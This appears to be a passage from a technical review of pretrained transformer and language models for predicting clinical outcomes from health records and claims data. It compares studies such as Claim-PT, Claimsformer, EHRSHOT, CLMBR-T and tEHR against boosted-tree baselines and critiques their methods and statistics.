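The first pretraining task is to predict the codes of the next visit. If vᵢ is the set of codes in visit i, training maximises

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁)

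The second task is to predict the broader categories, cᵢ, that the codes of a visit belong to:

L₂ = Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | vᵢ)

The network estimates the probability of each category as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b))), where hᵢ is its vector for the visit and each category has its own w and b. The diagnosis and procedure categories come from the Clinical Classifications Software, a standard grouping of codes.

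Zeng and colleagues added the second task, category prediction, to help with rare codes. Some of the 49,835 distinct codes in the claims, such as ICD-9 191.9 for brain cancer, are rare even in a database this large. A rare code's vector starts out random, and training can correct it only when the code occurs. Category prediction makes each occurrence more useful because all codes in a category share the same w, which the common codes have already trained. If the network gives the right category a probability of p, the correction pushes the visit's vector towards w by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This moves the rare code's vector towards those of the more common codes in its category. G-BERT did something similar by mixing category vectors into its input.

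The model trained on both tasks had the highest AUROC, but it was only slightly better than the one trained on next-visit prediction alone. Zeng and colleagues suspect that codes from the same category tend to occur together, so next-visit prediction already teaches much of the grouping. They didn't report separate results for patients with rare codes, where the second task should help most.

Another weakness of next-visit prediction is that chronic diagnoses recur at visit after visit, so a network can lower its loss by repeating what is already in the record. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, reduced this incentive in RAVEN, which they pretrained on hospital records from New York. They multiplied a code's contribution to the loss by λᵏ, where k is the number of times the code had already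 appeared. With λ = 0.5, the fourth appearance of a diabetes code counts for an eighth as much as the first. The correction is sensible, but it raised average AUROC for new diagnoses across seven diseases only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five.

### Suicide attempts and asthma admissions

The labelled cohorts are much smaller than the datasets they came from. The suicide dataset has about 79,000 patients, but Zeng and colleagues trained and tested on only 489 of them: 163 who had attempted suicide and 326 randomly chosen patients who had not. The task was to predict whether the next visit would involve an attempt. From 22,862 patients with asthma, they selected 572 who had been admitted to hospital for it and 1,097 who had not.

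The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs. The scores without fine-tuning come from the preprint by Zeng, Lin and Liu (2021), *Pre-training transformer-based framework on large-scale pediatric claims data*.

| Model | Suicide attempt | Asthma admission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model, sparse features | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Linear model, dense features | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Doctor AI (recurrent network) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
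| Dipole (recurrent network) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| TransE (transformer from scratch) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Claim-PT, not fine-tuned | 0.73–0.74 | 0.74 |
| Claim-PT, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Claim-PT beat the other transformer by 11 points on both tasks. Its lead over the better linear model was 10 points for suicide attempts but only 5 for asthma. Zeng and colleagues think the sparse linear model did well on asthma because the outcome depends on how often certain codes occur, such as those for earlier admissions. They didn't test boosted trees, which would probably have used the same information well.

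Oddly, the whole gain came from fine-tuning. Without it, Claim-PT was no better than a linear model, although one would expect a fixed pretrained vector to do relatively well on a small cohort. The researchers don't explain how they obtained a suicide risk from a network never trained to predict one. Presumably they fitted an output layer and left the other weights unchanged.

There are three reasons for caution about the 0.84. First, TransE is a different network from Claim-PT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Second, the test set was small. Zeng and colleagues give its size as 30% of the cohort in one place and half in another. At 30%, it would have about 49 cases and 98 controls, and a single AUROC of 0.84 would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.07. Third, and this could be the most serious problem, the labelled children may have been in the pretraining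 data. The paper describes pretraining on all available patient records and mentions holding patients out only for a separate transfer test. If the children were included, the network had already been trained to predict the visits it was later tested on. The unimpressive scores without fine-tuning suggest that it hadn't memorised much, but they don't rule the problem out.

The researchers tested transfer on two further datasets. The first was a held-out group of children from the same Ohio organisation, meant to imitate a second institution but sharing the same region and insurer. Pretraining improved performance there by more than 10%. The second was MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, where the improvement was under 5% and barely visible. Its patients are very different, with a median age of 65, against 10 in the Ohio data, and an average of 13 codes per visit instead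 of 2.8.

### Claimsformer: conditions that the claims don't name

Australian claims for medical services and prescriptions contain no diagnoses. Gerrard (2025), in *Longitudinal Health Transformer for Cancer Pathways Modelling*, describes Claimsformer, which she and colleagues first published in 2024 to infer chronic conditions from such claims. They pretrained it on 78,929 people aged 65 or over and took the labels from a national health survey. The two labelled cohorts had 1,127 people with cancer and 782 with mental health conditions. The model estimates whether people already have a condition, which is easier than predicting a new one because, for example, a metformin prescription is strong evidence of diabetes.

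Gerrard's main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. Claimsformer, or a variant also trained to predict age, had the best F1 score for all six conditions in the mental health cohort and for five of six in the cancer cohort. Boosted trees scored higher on the sixth, high cholesterol, with 62.7 against 53.9.

Gerrard also reduced the labelled data for diabetes. With a tenth of the data from the cancer cohort, the pretrained model had an F1 score of 67.3, compared with 29.8 for the same network trained from scratch. With 80% of the data, the scores were 88.4 and 86.7. The large gap on a tenth of the data is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks, because the training schedule favoured the pretrained model. Both networks had five passes through the data, with 128 patients per weight update. On a tenth of the data, that comes to perhaps five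 or ten updates, too few for a network with 38 million random weights to learn much.

The test sets were small here too. The mental health test set, a tenth of the cohort, had 78 people, about 16 of them with diabetes. The trees also received only a yes-or-no indicator for each claim item, so they couldn't use how often it occurred.

### The Japanese study

Aratake and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They randomly selected 32 of the 519 hospitals in a commercial Japanese claims database, covering April 2014 to November 2024, and kept the 2,294,687 patients with at least two codes. The median age at the first record was about 72. They assigned 70% of the patients to pretraining and 10% each to validation, testing and fine-tuning, with no patient in more than one group. The test patients were therefore new to the network, which isn't certain for Claim-PT.

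Pretraining extended masked-code prediction by also masking each selected item's age in days, so the network had to predict both the code and the age. The loss was the sum of a diagnosis term, a drug term and the squared error of the age.

The researchers built five models with four layers each and varied only the width, the number of values in each vector.

| Parameters | Width | Hours of pretraining | Loss on test patients |
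| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 million | 128 | 14.4 | 8.22 |
| 4.7 million | 256 | 25.0 | 7.88 |
| 11 million | 512 | 53.9 | 6.10 |
| 32 million | 1,024 | 107.3 | 5.93 |
| 101 million | 2,048 | 232.2 | 5.74 |

They then fine-tuned every model on 100, 500 and 1,000 labelled patients to predict four events within a year. Two were new diagnoses of primary hypertension (13.8% of patients) and chronic kidney disease (2.6%). The other two were first prescriptions of amlodipine (14.9%) and of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain and epilepsy (6.9%).

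### Pretrained against from-scratch weights

Aratake and colleagues also trained each of the five model sizes from random weights. Without this control, a good result for the 101-million-parameter model could mean either that it learned more in pretraining or that a wide network suits the task.

Pretrained models generally did better than from-scratch ones, but for some combinations of size, task and number of labelled patients, pretraining brought little or no benefit. The paper shows these scores only in charts, without an average gain to compare with the 6.5 points that pretraining added to Med-BERT's transformer on pancreatic cancer.

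The gains were clearer in AUPRC than in AUROC. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10 cases among 1,000 patients, a better model moves one case from the medium-risk group to the high-risk group and one healthy patient the other way. AUROC rises only from 0.833 to 0.843, while AUPRC rises by more than a quarter, from 0.064 to 0.082. Pretraining may therefore have helped mainly with patients near the top of the ranking, whom a clinic with limited staff would contact first.

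The from-scratch networks may have been undertrained. The paper lists one fine-tuning schedule, with a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 8 patients and, for 100 patients, at most 20 passes through the data, or 260 updates. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so no weight could move by much more than 0.003. Random starting weights are typically several times that size. With 1,000 patients the limit was 5,000 updates, so undertraining is less of a concern. The study may therefore overstate how much pretraining helps with the smallest samples.

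### How large a model is useful

The loss fell with every increase in size, but the predictions didn't always improve. For the two diagnoses, the model with 32 million or 101 million parameters did best. For the two drugs, AUPRC levelled off at 11 million parameters. Someone interested only in drug prescriptions could therefore use the 11-million-parameter model, which took 53.9 hours to pretrain, instead of a larger one that took 232.2.

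Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescribing follows guidelines and is therefore regular enough for a mid-sized model to learn, whereas the onset of disease depends on processes that the record only partly captures. This is plausible, but two tasks of each kind are too few to establish it. Patients in the drug tasks also had longer histories, with medians of 92 and 116 codes, compared with 49 and 81 in the diagnosis tasks. Performance on a different pair of drugs might have levelled off at a different model size.

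They also contrast their result with *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), where a model called Curiosity kept improving on clinical tasks as its size increased. Their explanation is that Curiosity generates whole patient timelines, which may need more capacity than a yes-or-no prediction.

RAVEN is evidence against that explanation, because it is also a generative model and its performance levelled off. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues trained it at eight sizes on data from about 900,000 patients, until the validation loss stopped improving. Going from 0.69 to 2.81 million parameters raised the average five-year AUROC from 0.706 to 0.748, but the 144-million-parameter version reached only 0.752, and larger ones did no better. Cutting the pretraining data to a tenth lowered the score to 0.723, even with a model size chosen to suit the smaller dataset. That is a much larger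 drop than the 0.004 lost by going from 144 million parameters to 2.81 million.

The amount of data is therefore at least as good an explanation for the Japanese plateau as the task. Aratake and colleagues pretrained on 1.6 million patients, and the median patient in the whole cohort had only 22 codes. Their two largest models overfitted early at the standard learning rates and needed lower ones, as one would expect if there were too little data. Repeating the experiment with all 519 hospitals would help show whether the task or the amount of data limits performance.

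Much larger models can also be useful when pretraining data and labelled data are both plentiful. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, pretrained on more than 3 million patients from Taiwan's national insurance claims and 2 million from the United States. They fine-tuned on large labelled cohorts for 11 diseases, including over 100,000 cases of heart failure. The table shows averages over the 11 diseases.

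| Parameters | Taiwan, AUROC | Taiwan, AUPRC | US, AUROC | US, AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 0.951 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.313 |
| 1 billion | 0.950 | 0.749 | 0.915 | 0.342 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.950 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.353 |
| LightGBM on code counts | 0.934 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.253 |

On the Taiwanese claims, increasing the model's size raised AUPRC by 4 points but didn't change AUROC, so reporting only AUROC would have hidden the benefit of the extra parameters. Sun and colleagues also trained the 160-million-parameter model without pretraining. On the US patients it scored 0.884, above LightGBM, and pretraining on both countries' data raised this to 0.912. About half of the pretrained model's lead over LightGBM therefore came from the transformer itself and half from pretraining. However, the model without pretraining was trained on many thousands of labelled cases,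 so the split would probably be different with a few hundred.

### Against boosted trees

On each of the four Japanese tasks, the best of the five pretrained models had a higher AUPRC than LightGBM trained on code counts. This is a better test than the evaluations of Med-BERT and Claim-PT, which didn't include boosted trees. Aratake and colleagues also tuned LightGBM properly, using cross-validation to compare 324 combinations of settings.

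The comparison still gives the transformers an advantage, because the researchers appear to have picked the best of the five model sizes by its score on the test patients. If the five models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. LightGBM, with only one score, gets no such boost. Choosing the size on validation patients and then testing only that model would avoid this problem. The paper claims a consistent win only for the best size on each task. A hospital with 100 labelled patients would have to choose a size in advance, and it can't tell from this result whether its choice would beat LightGBM.

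Three random samples of labelled patients are also too few to rule out luck, since one or other of two equally good methods would win on all three a quarter of the time. Luck is less likely because the pretrained models won on four tasks, although all four used the same pretrained networks. Aratake and colleagues describe redrawing the patients but not repeating the pretraining, so the results don't show how much different starting weights would change the ranking of the sizes.

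LightGBM may also have been at a disadvantage on the smallest samples. By default, it doesn't make splits that leave fewer than 20 patients on one side, and the paper doesn't list this setting among those tuned. With 100 patients, a tree then can't use a code that only 15 of them have, however informative it is. Logistic regression has no such limit and did well on small samples in the first Med-BERT study, but the Japanese study didn't include it.

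The balanced training samples understate the labelling effort. A sample of 100 patients contained 50 who developed the condition. Only 2.6% of patients developed chronic kidney disease, so a hospital would have to go through about 1,900 records to find 50 cases, and about 19,000 to assemble the balanced sample of 1,000. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three cases, and the study doesn't show how well any of the models would perform when trained on so few. It also didn't measure calibration. Without a correction, a model trained on balanced samples would put the odds of kidney disease about 37 times too high.

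Pretraining, fine-tuning and testing all used data from the same 32 hospitals, although the other 487 hospitals in the database could have served as an external test. The database also doesn't reliably link a patient's records across hospitals, so a "new" diagnosis of hypertension may be only the first at that hospital, in someone whom another doctor has treated for years.

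## EHRSHOT: few-shot tests at Stanford, and language models as rivals

The smallest training sets in the Japanese study had 100 patients. The smallest in *EHRSHOT*, the 2023 benchmark from Stanford, have two examples, one with the outcome and one without. Its developers released both the patient records and the weights of their pretrained model, CLMBR-T-base (CLMBR-T below), so other researchers could test rival methods on the same patients. Some of these methods use general language models, which take the record as text and need no pretraining on medical codes.

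### Fifteen tasks

The benchmark contains the coded records of 6,739 adult patients, with 41.6 million events. The developers picked people who had the outcomes to be predicted, plus others for comparison, so the group has had far more medical care than Stanford's patients in general. The average record has 6,174 events and 136 visits, compared with 707 and 28 in the data used for pretraining.

| Group | Tasks | Time of prediction | Training examples per task | With the outcome |
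| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital operations | Stay of a week or more, transfer to intensive care, readmission within 30 days | End of the day of admission (for readmission, of discharge) | 2,402–2,609 | 113–681 |
| Laboratory results | Low platelets, high potassium, low blood sugar, low sodium, anaemia | Just before the result | 68,776–122,108 | 1,065–20,181 |
| New diagnoses within a year | Hypertension, high blood fats, pancreatic cancer, coeliac disease, lupus, heart attack | End of the day of discharge | 1,260–2,623 | 62–205 |
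| Chest X-ray | 14 possible findings | 24 hours before the report | 7,481 | 4,771 |

One patient can supply many examples. The laboratory tasks have tens of thousands each, but these come from only about 2,000 people.

For each task, the developers trained models on k examples with the outcome and k without, with k ranging from 1 to 128, and then on the full training set. They used another k of each to choose the settings, so k = 64 requires 256 labelled examples in total. They repeated each small experiment five times with different samples and always tested on the full test set.

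Some of the test sets have very few cases. Only 13 test patients develop coeliac disease, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.16. Coeliac disease makes up a sixth of the average for new diagnoses, so small differences in that average mean little.

### CLMBR-T

CLMBR-T has 141 million parameters. Its developers pretrained it with next-code prediction on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, which took about four days on a single graphics processor. To save computation, each of its 12 layers attends only to the most recent 496 events. Each layer can pass information on by up to 496 positions, so the full model has a reach of 5,952 events, nearly the length of an average EHRSHOT record.

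The model also takes test results as input. The developers split each test's values into ten ranges with about the same number of results in each, and made each range a token, so an HbA1c of 7.4% and one of 5.2% can be different tokens.

The benchmark mainly compares a linear probe on CLMBR-T's output with LightGBM trained on code counts. Logistic regression and random forests trained on the same counts did about as well as LightGBM. The benchmark doesn't include the same transformer trained from scratch, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

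### Where the lead appears and where it reverses

With up to 64 examples per class, CLMBR-T had a higher average AUROC than the boosted trees in all four groups. With one example per class, neither model learned much. CLMBR-T's lead was generally largest between 8 and 128 examples per class and then narrowed. For new diagnoses, the trees did better at 128 examples per class and on the full training set.

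The developers published these results as charts. Hegselmann and colleagues reran the benchmark in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* and reported numbers for the full training sets. The table also includes the original count baseline, from the May 2025 version of their paper, and a stronger one they built later.

| Model | Hospital operations | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average |
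| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, original counts | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.656 | 0.719 |
| Boosted trees, with test values and time windows | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| CLMBR-T with linear probe | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |

The EHRSHOT paper suggests two reasons for the reversal on new diagnoses. First, the network is pretrained to predict the next code, but these diagnoses can be up to a year away. Second, if a few codes are closely tied to a disease, boosted trees can pick them out once there are enough examples, while a linear probe can only use what the fixed vector already contains. Fine-tuning the whole network might solve the second problem, but it could also overfit with 62 to 205 positive examples.

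For the laboratory tasks, the original trees received only the fact that a test had taken place, while CLMBR-T also received the result. Past results matter a great deal here, since a patient's last platelet count helps predict the next one. In the stronger baseline, which gave the trees values and time windows, their AUROC for laboratory results rose by 11 points, slightly past CLMBR-T's. Much of CLMBR-T's original 10-point lead was therefore probably due to better inputs, not pretraining.

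Averaged over the four groups, the stronger trees scored 0.777 and CLMBR-T scored 0.769. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that count-based models generally outperformed CLMBR. CLMBR-T kept a clear lead only on chest X-rays.

Hegselmann and colleagues found that even the stronger trees did worse than the pretrained CLMBR-T on the smallest training sets, but often caught up by 64 or 128 examples per class. A hospital with 20 labelled cases would therefore have good reason to use CLMBR-T, but one with 200 would have to test it against the trees.

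That advice applies most directly to Stanford. The developers kept the test patients out of pretraining, but the model had still learned from the same hospitals, with the same coding habits and the same laboratories. They expected it to do worse elsewhere and had no data from another institution to measure by how much. (The developers of two later models, ReClaim for insurance claims and BERT-LER for asthma, also tested theirs on EHRSHOT.)

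### A record as a list of phrases

CLMBR-T has a fixed vocabulary and needs millions of private records for pretraining. Hegselmann and colleagues tried to avoid both by replacing each code with its description. They list the descriptions one per line, with any value and unit, and put a task instruction at the top. For the invented patient in the first section, the list would include "Type 2 diabetes", "Metformin" and an HbA1c of 7.4%.

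They then convert this text into a vector with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Its developers adapted an ordinary language model with contrastive learning, which makes the vectors of related texts more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar. A linear probe then makes the prediction from the vector, as with CLMBR-T.

To fit a long record into 8,192 tokens, the researchers kept only the latest occurrence of each code. The text therefore doesn't show whether a patient has had one admission for heart failure or ten, although the trees use that information. The text also leaves out dates, and adding them slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.769 to 0.765. Keeping the first occurrence of each code instead of the latest lowered it more, to 0.721, mainly because old test results predict new ones poorly.

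On the full training sets, the language model and CLMBR-T both had an average AUROC of 0.769. The language model did better on chest X-rays (0.722 against 0.713) and worse on hospital operations (0.797 against 0.824). Of the 15 tasks, it was significantly better on three and significantly worse on two. With 8 examples per class, it was significantly better on four and worse on one, and with 64, better on three and worse on two. *Author Correction* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) confirms these few-shot figures, because the text of the original article had given the figures for a different dataset.

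With 8 examples per class, the language model was significantly better than the stronger trees on eight tasks and worse on none. With 64, it was better on one and worse on two. Much like CLMBR-T, it had a clear advantage over counts when there were few labels and none when there were more.

Pretraining on medical codes was therefore not necessary to match CLMBR-T on its home hospital's data. But the language model was itself pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens of general text, compared with 1.8 billion clinical events for CLMBR-T. The two models also seem to have learned partly different things, since a logistic regression on both models' vectors scored 0.788, higher than either alone, though only about a point above the stronger trees.

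The size of the language model matters too. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.759 and the 0.6-billion version 0.727. Even the smaller version has more than four times as many parameters as CLMBR-T, so pretraining on patient records uses parameters far more efficiently.

CLMBR-T also ran faster, converting all the benchmark's examples into vectors in about six minutes, while the 8-billion-parameter language model took nearly 22 hours, over 200 times as long. The difference would matter to a hospital that wanted daily predictions for all its patients. It would hardly matter for a single study of a few hundred patients, and by using the language model the hospital would avoid having to collect data for pretraining.

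Hegselmann and colleagues also asked a related language model, Qwen3-8B, for a yes-or-no answer directly. With no labelled examples, its AUROC was 0.611. Two examples in the prompt raised this to 0.636, and adding more didn't help. Fine-tuning wasn't worthwhile at these sizes. With 128 examples per class, the fine-tuned models scored 0.717 and 0.719, while a logistic regression on the unchanged embedding model's vectors scored 0.733.

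### UK Biobank: the same models away from Stanford

Hegselmann and colleagues then tested the models on 387,464 participants in UK Biobank, the British cohort that Yildiz and colleagues used for BEHRT. The tasks were to predict death, hospital admission and the onset of 23 diseases within a year. The data had 50,702 distinct codes, but the researchers could map only 7,969 (16%) to CLMBR-T's vocabulary, so CLMBR-T could use only a quarter of all recorded events.

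| Model | Death | Hospital admission | 23 new diagnoses | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLMBR-T | 0.801 | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Language model, all codes | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| Language model, only codes that CLMBR-T can use | 0.806 | 0.687 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.780 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.708 |

The language model did better than CLMBR-T by 1.5 points on average, and significantly better on 6 of the 25 tasks, but CLMBR-T lacked much of each record. When the researchers restricted the language model to the codes available to CLMBR-T, its lead shrank by about half, and it was significantly better on only two tasks.

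The boosted trees had the best score for hospital admission and by far the worst for new diagnoses. The researchers suspect that the trees struggled to learn from such rare outcomes. In the May 2025 version of the paper, trees on counts had scored 0.703 on the 23 diseases, which also suggests that the 0.634 is due more to a poor fit than to a limit of counts. I would not conclude from this table that counts transfer badly.

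### Summaries written for the task

When the input is a plain list of descriptions, the logistic regression has to learn which details matter. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, had a language model organise the record first, and tried two ways of doing this, also on EHRSHOT.

In the first, GPT5-Mini reads 40 training records, half from patients with the outcome. To vary these records, the researchers group similar records in each class into 20 clusters and take the most central record from each cluster. From the 40 records, the model writes a rubric, a list of the items to extract for that task. For heart attacks, the items include recent chest pain, kidney function and diabetes. The language model then fills in the rubric for every patient. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 writes a program that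 fills it in, which avoids running a language model on each record and lets clinicians check what the program extracts.

In the second way, GPT5-Mini writes a free-form summary of each patient for the task in question, without a shared list of items. It uses headings for risk factors, protective factors and important unknowns, and ends by weighing the evidence. In both cases, Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns the result into a vector for a logistic regression.

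With 10 examples per class, the summaries reached an AUROC of 0.701 and the rubrics 0.649, while CLMBR-T, boosted trees on counts and the plain text were all near 0.60. With all the training data, the scores were 0.772 for summaries, 0.763 for rubrics and 0.725 for CLMBR-T. (CLMBR-T's score is lower than the earlier 0.769 because Demirel and colleagues used only part of the data for some tasks, to limit the number of calls to the language model.)

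The summaries may work so well with few labels because GPT5-Mini adds medical knowledge to them. To test this, the researchers removed the interpretation from the summaries and kept the facts. Performance fell noticeably on small training sets and hardly at all on the full ones. GPT5-Mini might add, for example, that a new thiazide prescription makes low sodium more likely. This helps a classifier trained on 20 examples, but one trained on thousands can learn the link from the data.

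The rubric draws on 40 labelled records, so with 10 examples per class it appears to use more labels than the 20 that the classifier trains on. This doesn't affect the free summaries, which scored better. However, their lead with all the data might be smaller against Hegselmann and colleagues' trees, which had both time windows and test values and slightly outscored CLMBR-T on the full data. The count baseline here had time windows but, as far as the description goes, no test values, and CLMBR-T was the strongest baseline.

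### tEHR: pretraining a language model on records

The language models discussed so far had no pretraining on patient records. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, from November 2026, adds this step. The researchers' method, tEHR, writes each record as text in chronological order, with test values and the time between events. They train Mistral-7B, a general language model, to predict the next token in the records of about 292,000 patients, then fine-tune it on labelled examples for each task.

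Changing all 7 billion parameters would be expensive, so both stages use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Only these change during training.

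The data are from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The tasks are to predict death in intensive care, return to intensive care, death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. The table gives AUPRC, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.028 | 0.212 |
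| Mistral-7B, no training on the task | 0.109 | 0.147 | 0.048 | 0.232 |
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.483 |
| Code-based transformer, pretrained on MIMIC-IV | 0.370 | 0.456 | 0.281 | 0.531 |
| CLMBR-T, linear probe | 0.235 | 0.340 | 0.204 | 0.409 |
| CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.406 | 0.428 | 0.328 | 0.515 |
| tEHR with Mistral-7B | 0.424 | 0.498 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

tEHR did best on all four tasks. Simply asking the language model for an answer (zero-shot prompting) was far behind, and for return to intensive care it was barely better than guessing. XGBoost had only code counts, without test values or time windows. After what those additions did for the trees on EHRSHOT, its scores here probably understate what boosted trees can do.

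CLMBR-T, with a fiftieth of Mistral's parameters, came within 2 points of tEHR on death in intensive care and within 1 point on death in hospital, even though the researchers could map only 79.4% of the recorded events to its vocabulary and left out the rest. It also received at most 496 events per patient, compared with up to 2,048 for the other transformer. And it was pretrained on Stanford's patients, whereas the other transformer and tEHR were pretrained on records from the Boston hospital itself. The results therefore don't show that text is a better basis than codes when both models have the full record.

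Fine-tuning CLMBR-T raised its AUROC by 3 to 7 points, and its AUPRC for death in intensive care from 0.235 to 0.406. With a linear probe, CLMBR-T had a lower AUROC than XGBoost on two of the four tasks, but after fine-tuning its AUROC was higher on all four. EHRSHOT's linear-probe results may therefore understate CLMBR-T's performance where labels are plentiful, as they are for the benchmark's laboratory tasks.

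The tEHR researchers also tested their method with parts removed. Without pretraining on patient records, AUROC fell on all four tasks, even though the model kept its general language training and the same fine-tuning. General language training was therefore not a full substitute for training on patient histories. AUROC also fell when the researchers kept the record pretraining but fitted only an output layer for the task. Results were worst when they omitted both the record pretraining and the fine-tuning.

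This seems to conflict with the EHRSHOT result, where a language model without any such training matched CLMBR-T. But Qwen3-Embedding-8B, unlike Mistral-7B, was trained specifically to produce useful vectors. The MIMIC-IV tasks also had far more labelled data, between 75,000 and 426,000 training examples, so they can't show whether pretraining a language model on records would help with a cohort of 200.

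The wording of the descriptions also mattered. Replacing each description with a meaningless identifier, or swapping descriptions between events of the same type, lowered AUROC substantially on every task. Removing test values also lowered it, but removing the time between events had little effect, much as dates hadn't helped on EHRSHOT.

They also gave Mistral-7B a new token for each medical code and trained it in the same two stages. AUROC dropped from 0.887 to 0.772 for death in intensive care, but by only 0.9 points for readmission. They take this as evidence that the descriptions help and that network size alone isn't enough. That is probably right, but the much smaller code-based transformer scored 0.866 on death in intensive care, so a network built for language may just be a poor choice for codes whose vectors start out random.

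tEHR's predicted risks were well calibrated for the two readmission tasks, with an average gap between predicted and observed risk of about half a percentage point. For the mortality tasks, other models did better on some measures of calibration. Pretraining tEHR on the records took 85 hours on one graphics processor, similar to the 96 hours for the code-based transformer. Fine-tuning for death in intensive care took another 26 hours, against 1.5 for CLMBR-T. A single prediction takes tEHR 0.3 seconds, which is slow compared with CLMBR-T's 0.004 but fast enough for a clinic.

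The researchers also used tEHR to predict pancreatic cancer a year ahead from British general practice records, which contain over 241,000 distinct codes. tEHR did best there too, but they left CLMBR-T out of the comparison because they found no mapping between its vocabulary and the British codes.

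## Choosing the pretraining task: patients treated with doxorubicin

Most of the pretraining described so far taught the network to predict codes, regardless of the outcome of interest. But a large database often records that outcome for patients outside the small cohort, and a network could first learn to predict it in those patients. *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models* (Mataraso, D’Souza and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on patients at Stanford.

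### 5,525 patients and 405,679 others

Doxorubicin is a widely used chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. Mataraso and colleagues cite research that found this damage in about 9% of patients, mostly within a year of finishing chemotherapy. Stanford's records contain only 5,525 people who received the drug. Within 12 months, 521 of them (9.4%) had a major adverse cardiac event, a combined outcome that usually includes heart attacks and strokes.

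The researchers pretrained on 405,679 other Stanford patients, all prescribed blood-pressure drugs. Anyone who had received both kinds of drug went only into the doxorubicin cohort, so the groups don't overlap. Patients on blood-pressure drugs are a sensible choice because heart events are about as common among them (10.2%) as in the doxorubicin cohort. Because the group is much larger, it contains 41,653 events, 80 times as many.

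The match is imperfect because doxorubicin damages the heart muscle directly, while heart events in people with high blood pressure mostly have other causes. A network trained on the larger group can learn who is at risk of heart disease in general, but probably not who is unusually sensitive to the drug.

### Three starting points for one network

Mataraso and colleagues trained the same type of transformer in three ways. The baseline had no pretraining. They pretrained a self-supervised model on the larger group to predict masked codes, with 15% of the tokens hidden, and a supervised model on the same group to predict heart events within 12 months. They then fine-tuned both pretrained models on the doxorubicin patients.

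The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, and the baseline could differ in number of layers and width. This makes the comparison fairer than those for Med-BERT and the Japanese model, where a very low learning rate may have held back the networks trained from scratch.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on 50 random splits of the doxorubicin cohort. Each time they trained on 70% of the patients (about 3,870, with about 365 heart events), used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 15%. They averaged each patient's predicted risk over the splits in which that patient was in the test set, typically seven or eight. The scores are therefore for a small ensemble, and a single model would probably do slightly worse.

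| Pretraining | Heart events, AUROC | Heart events, AUPRC | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Self-supervised | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Supervised, on heart events | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 521 events, an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.03. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise, because all three made predictions for the same patients.

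### Heart events

Supervised pretraining raised AUROC for heart events by 6 points, which is too much to put down to chance, and AUPRC from 0.14 to 0.23. Self-supervised pretraining added 1 point to each, which could easily be chance.

The weak result for self-supervision is a little surprising, because it often helps in cohorts of this size. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) compares a network for predicting death in intensive care with and without pretraining, on training sets of 100 to 9,506 examples. Pretraining improved AUPRC at all sizes above 500, and the gain was clearest below 5,000. In *Pretrained transformers applied to clinical studies improve predictions of treatment efficacy*, pretraining on an unlabelled cancer registry raised the average C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, from 0.583 to 0.617 in four small cancer datasets.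 The comparison is loose because those networks learned from vital signs and from clinical and genetic data.

Mataraso and colleagues suggest that masked-code prediction didn't capture the patterns most relevant to heart events. The pretraining group was also small compared with the many millions of patients used to train Med-BERT.

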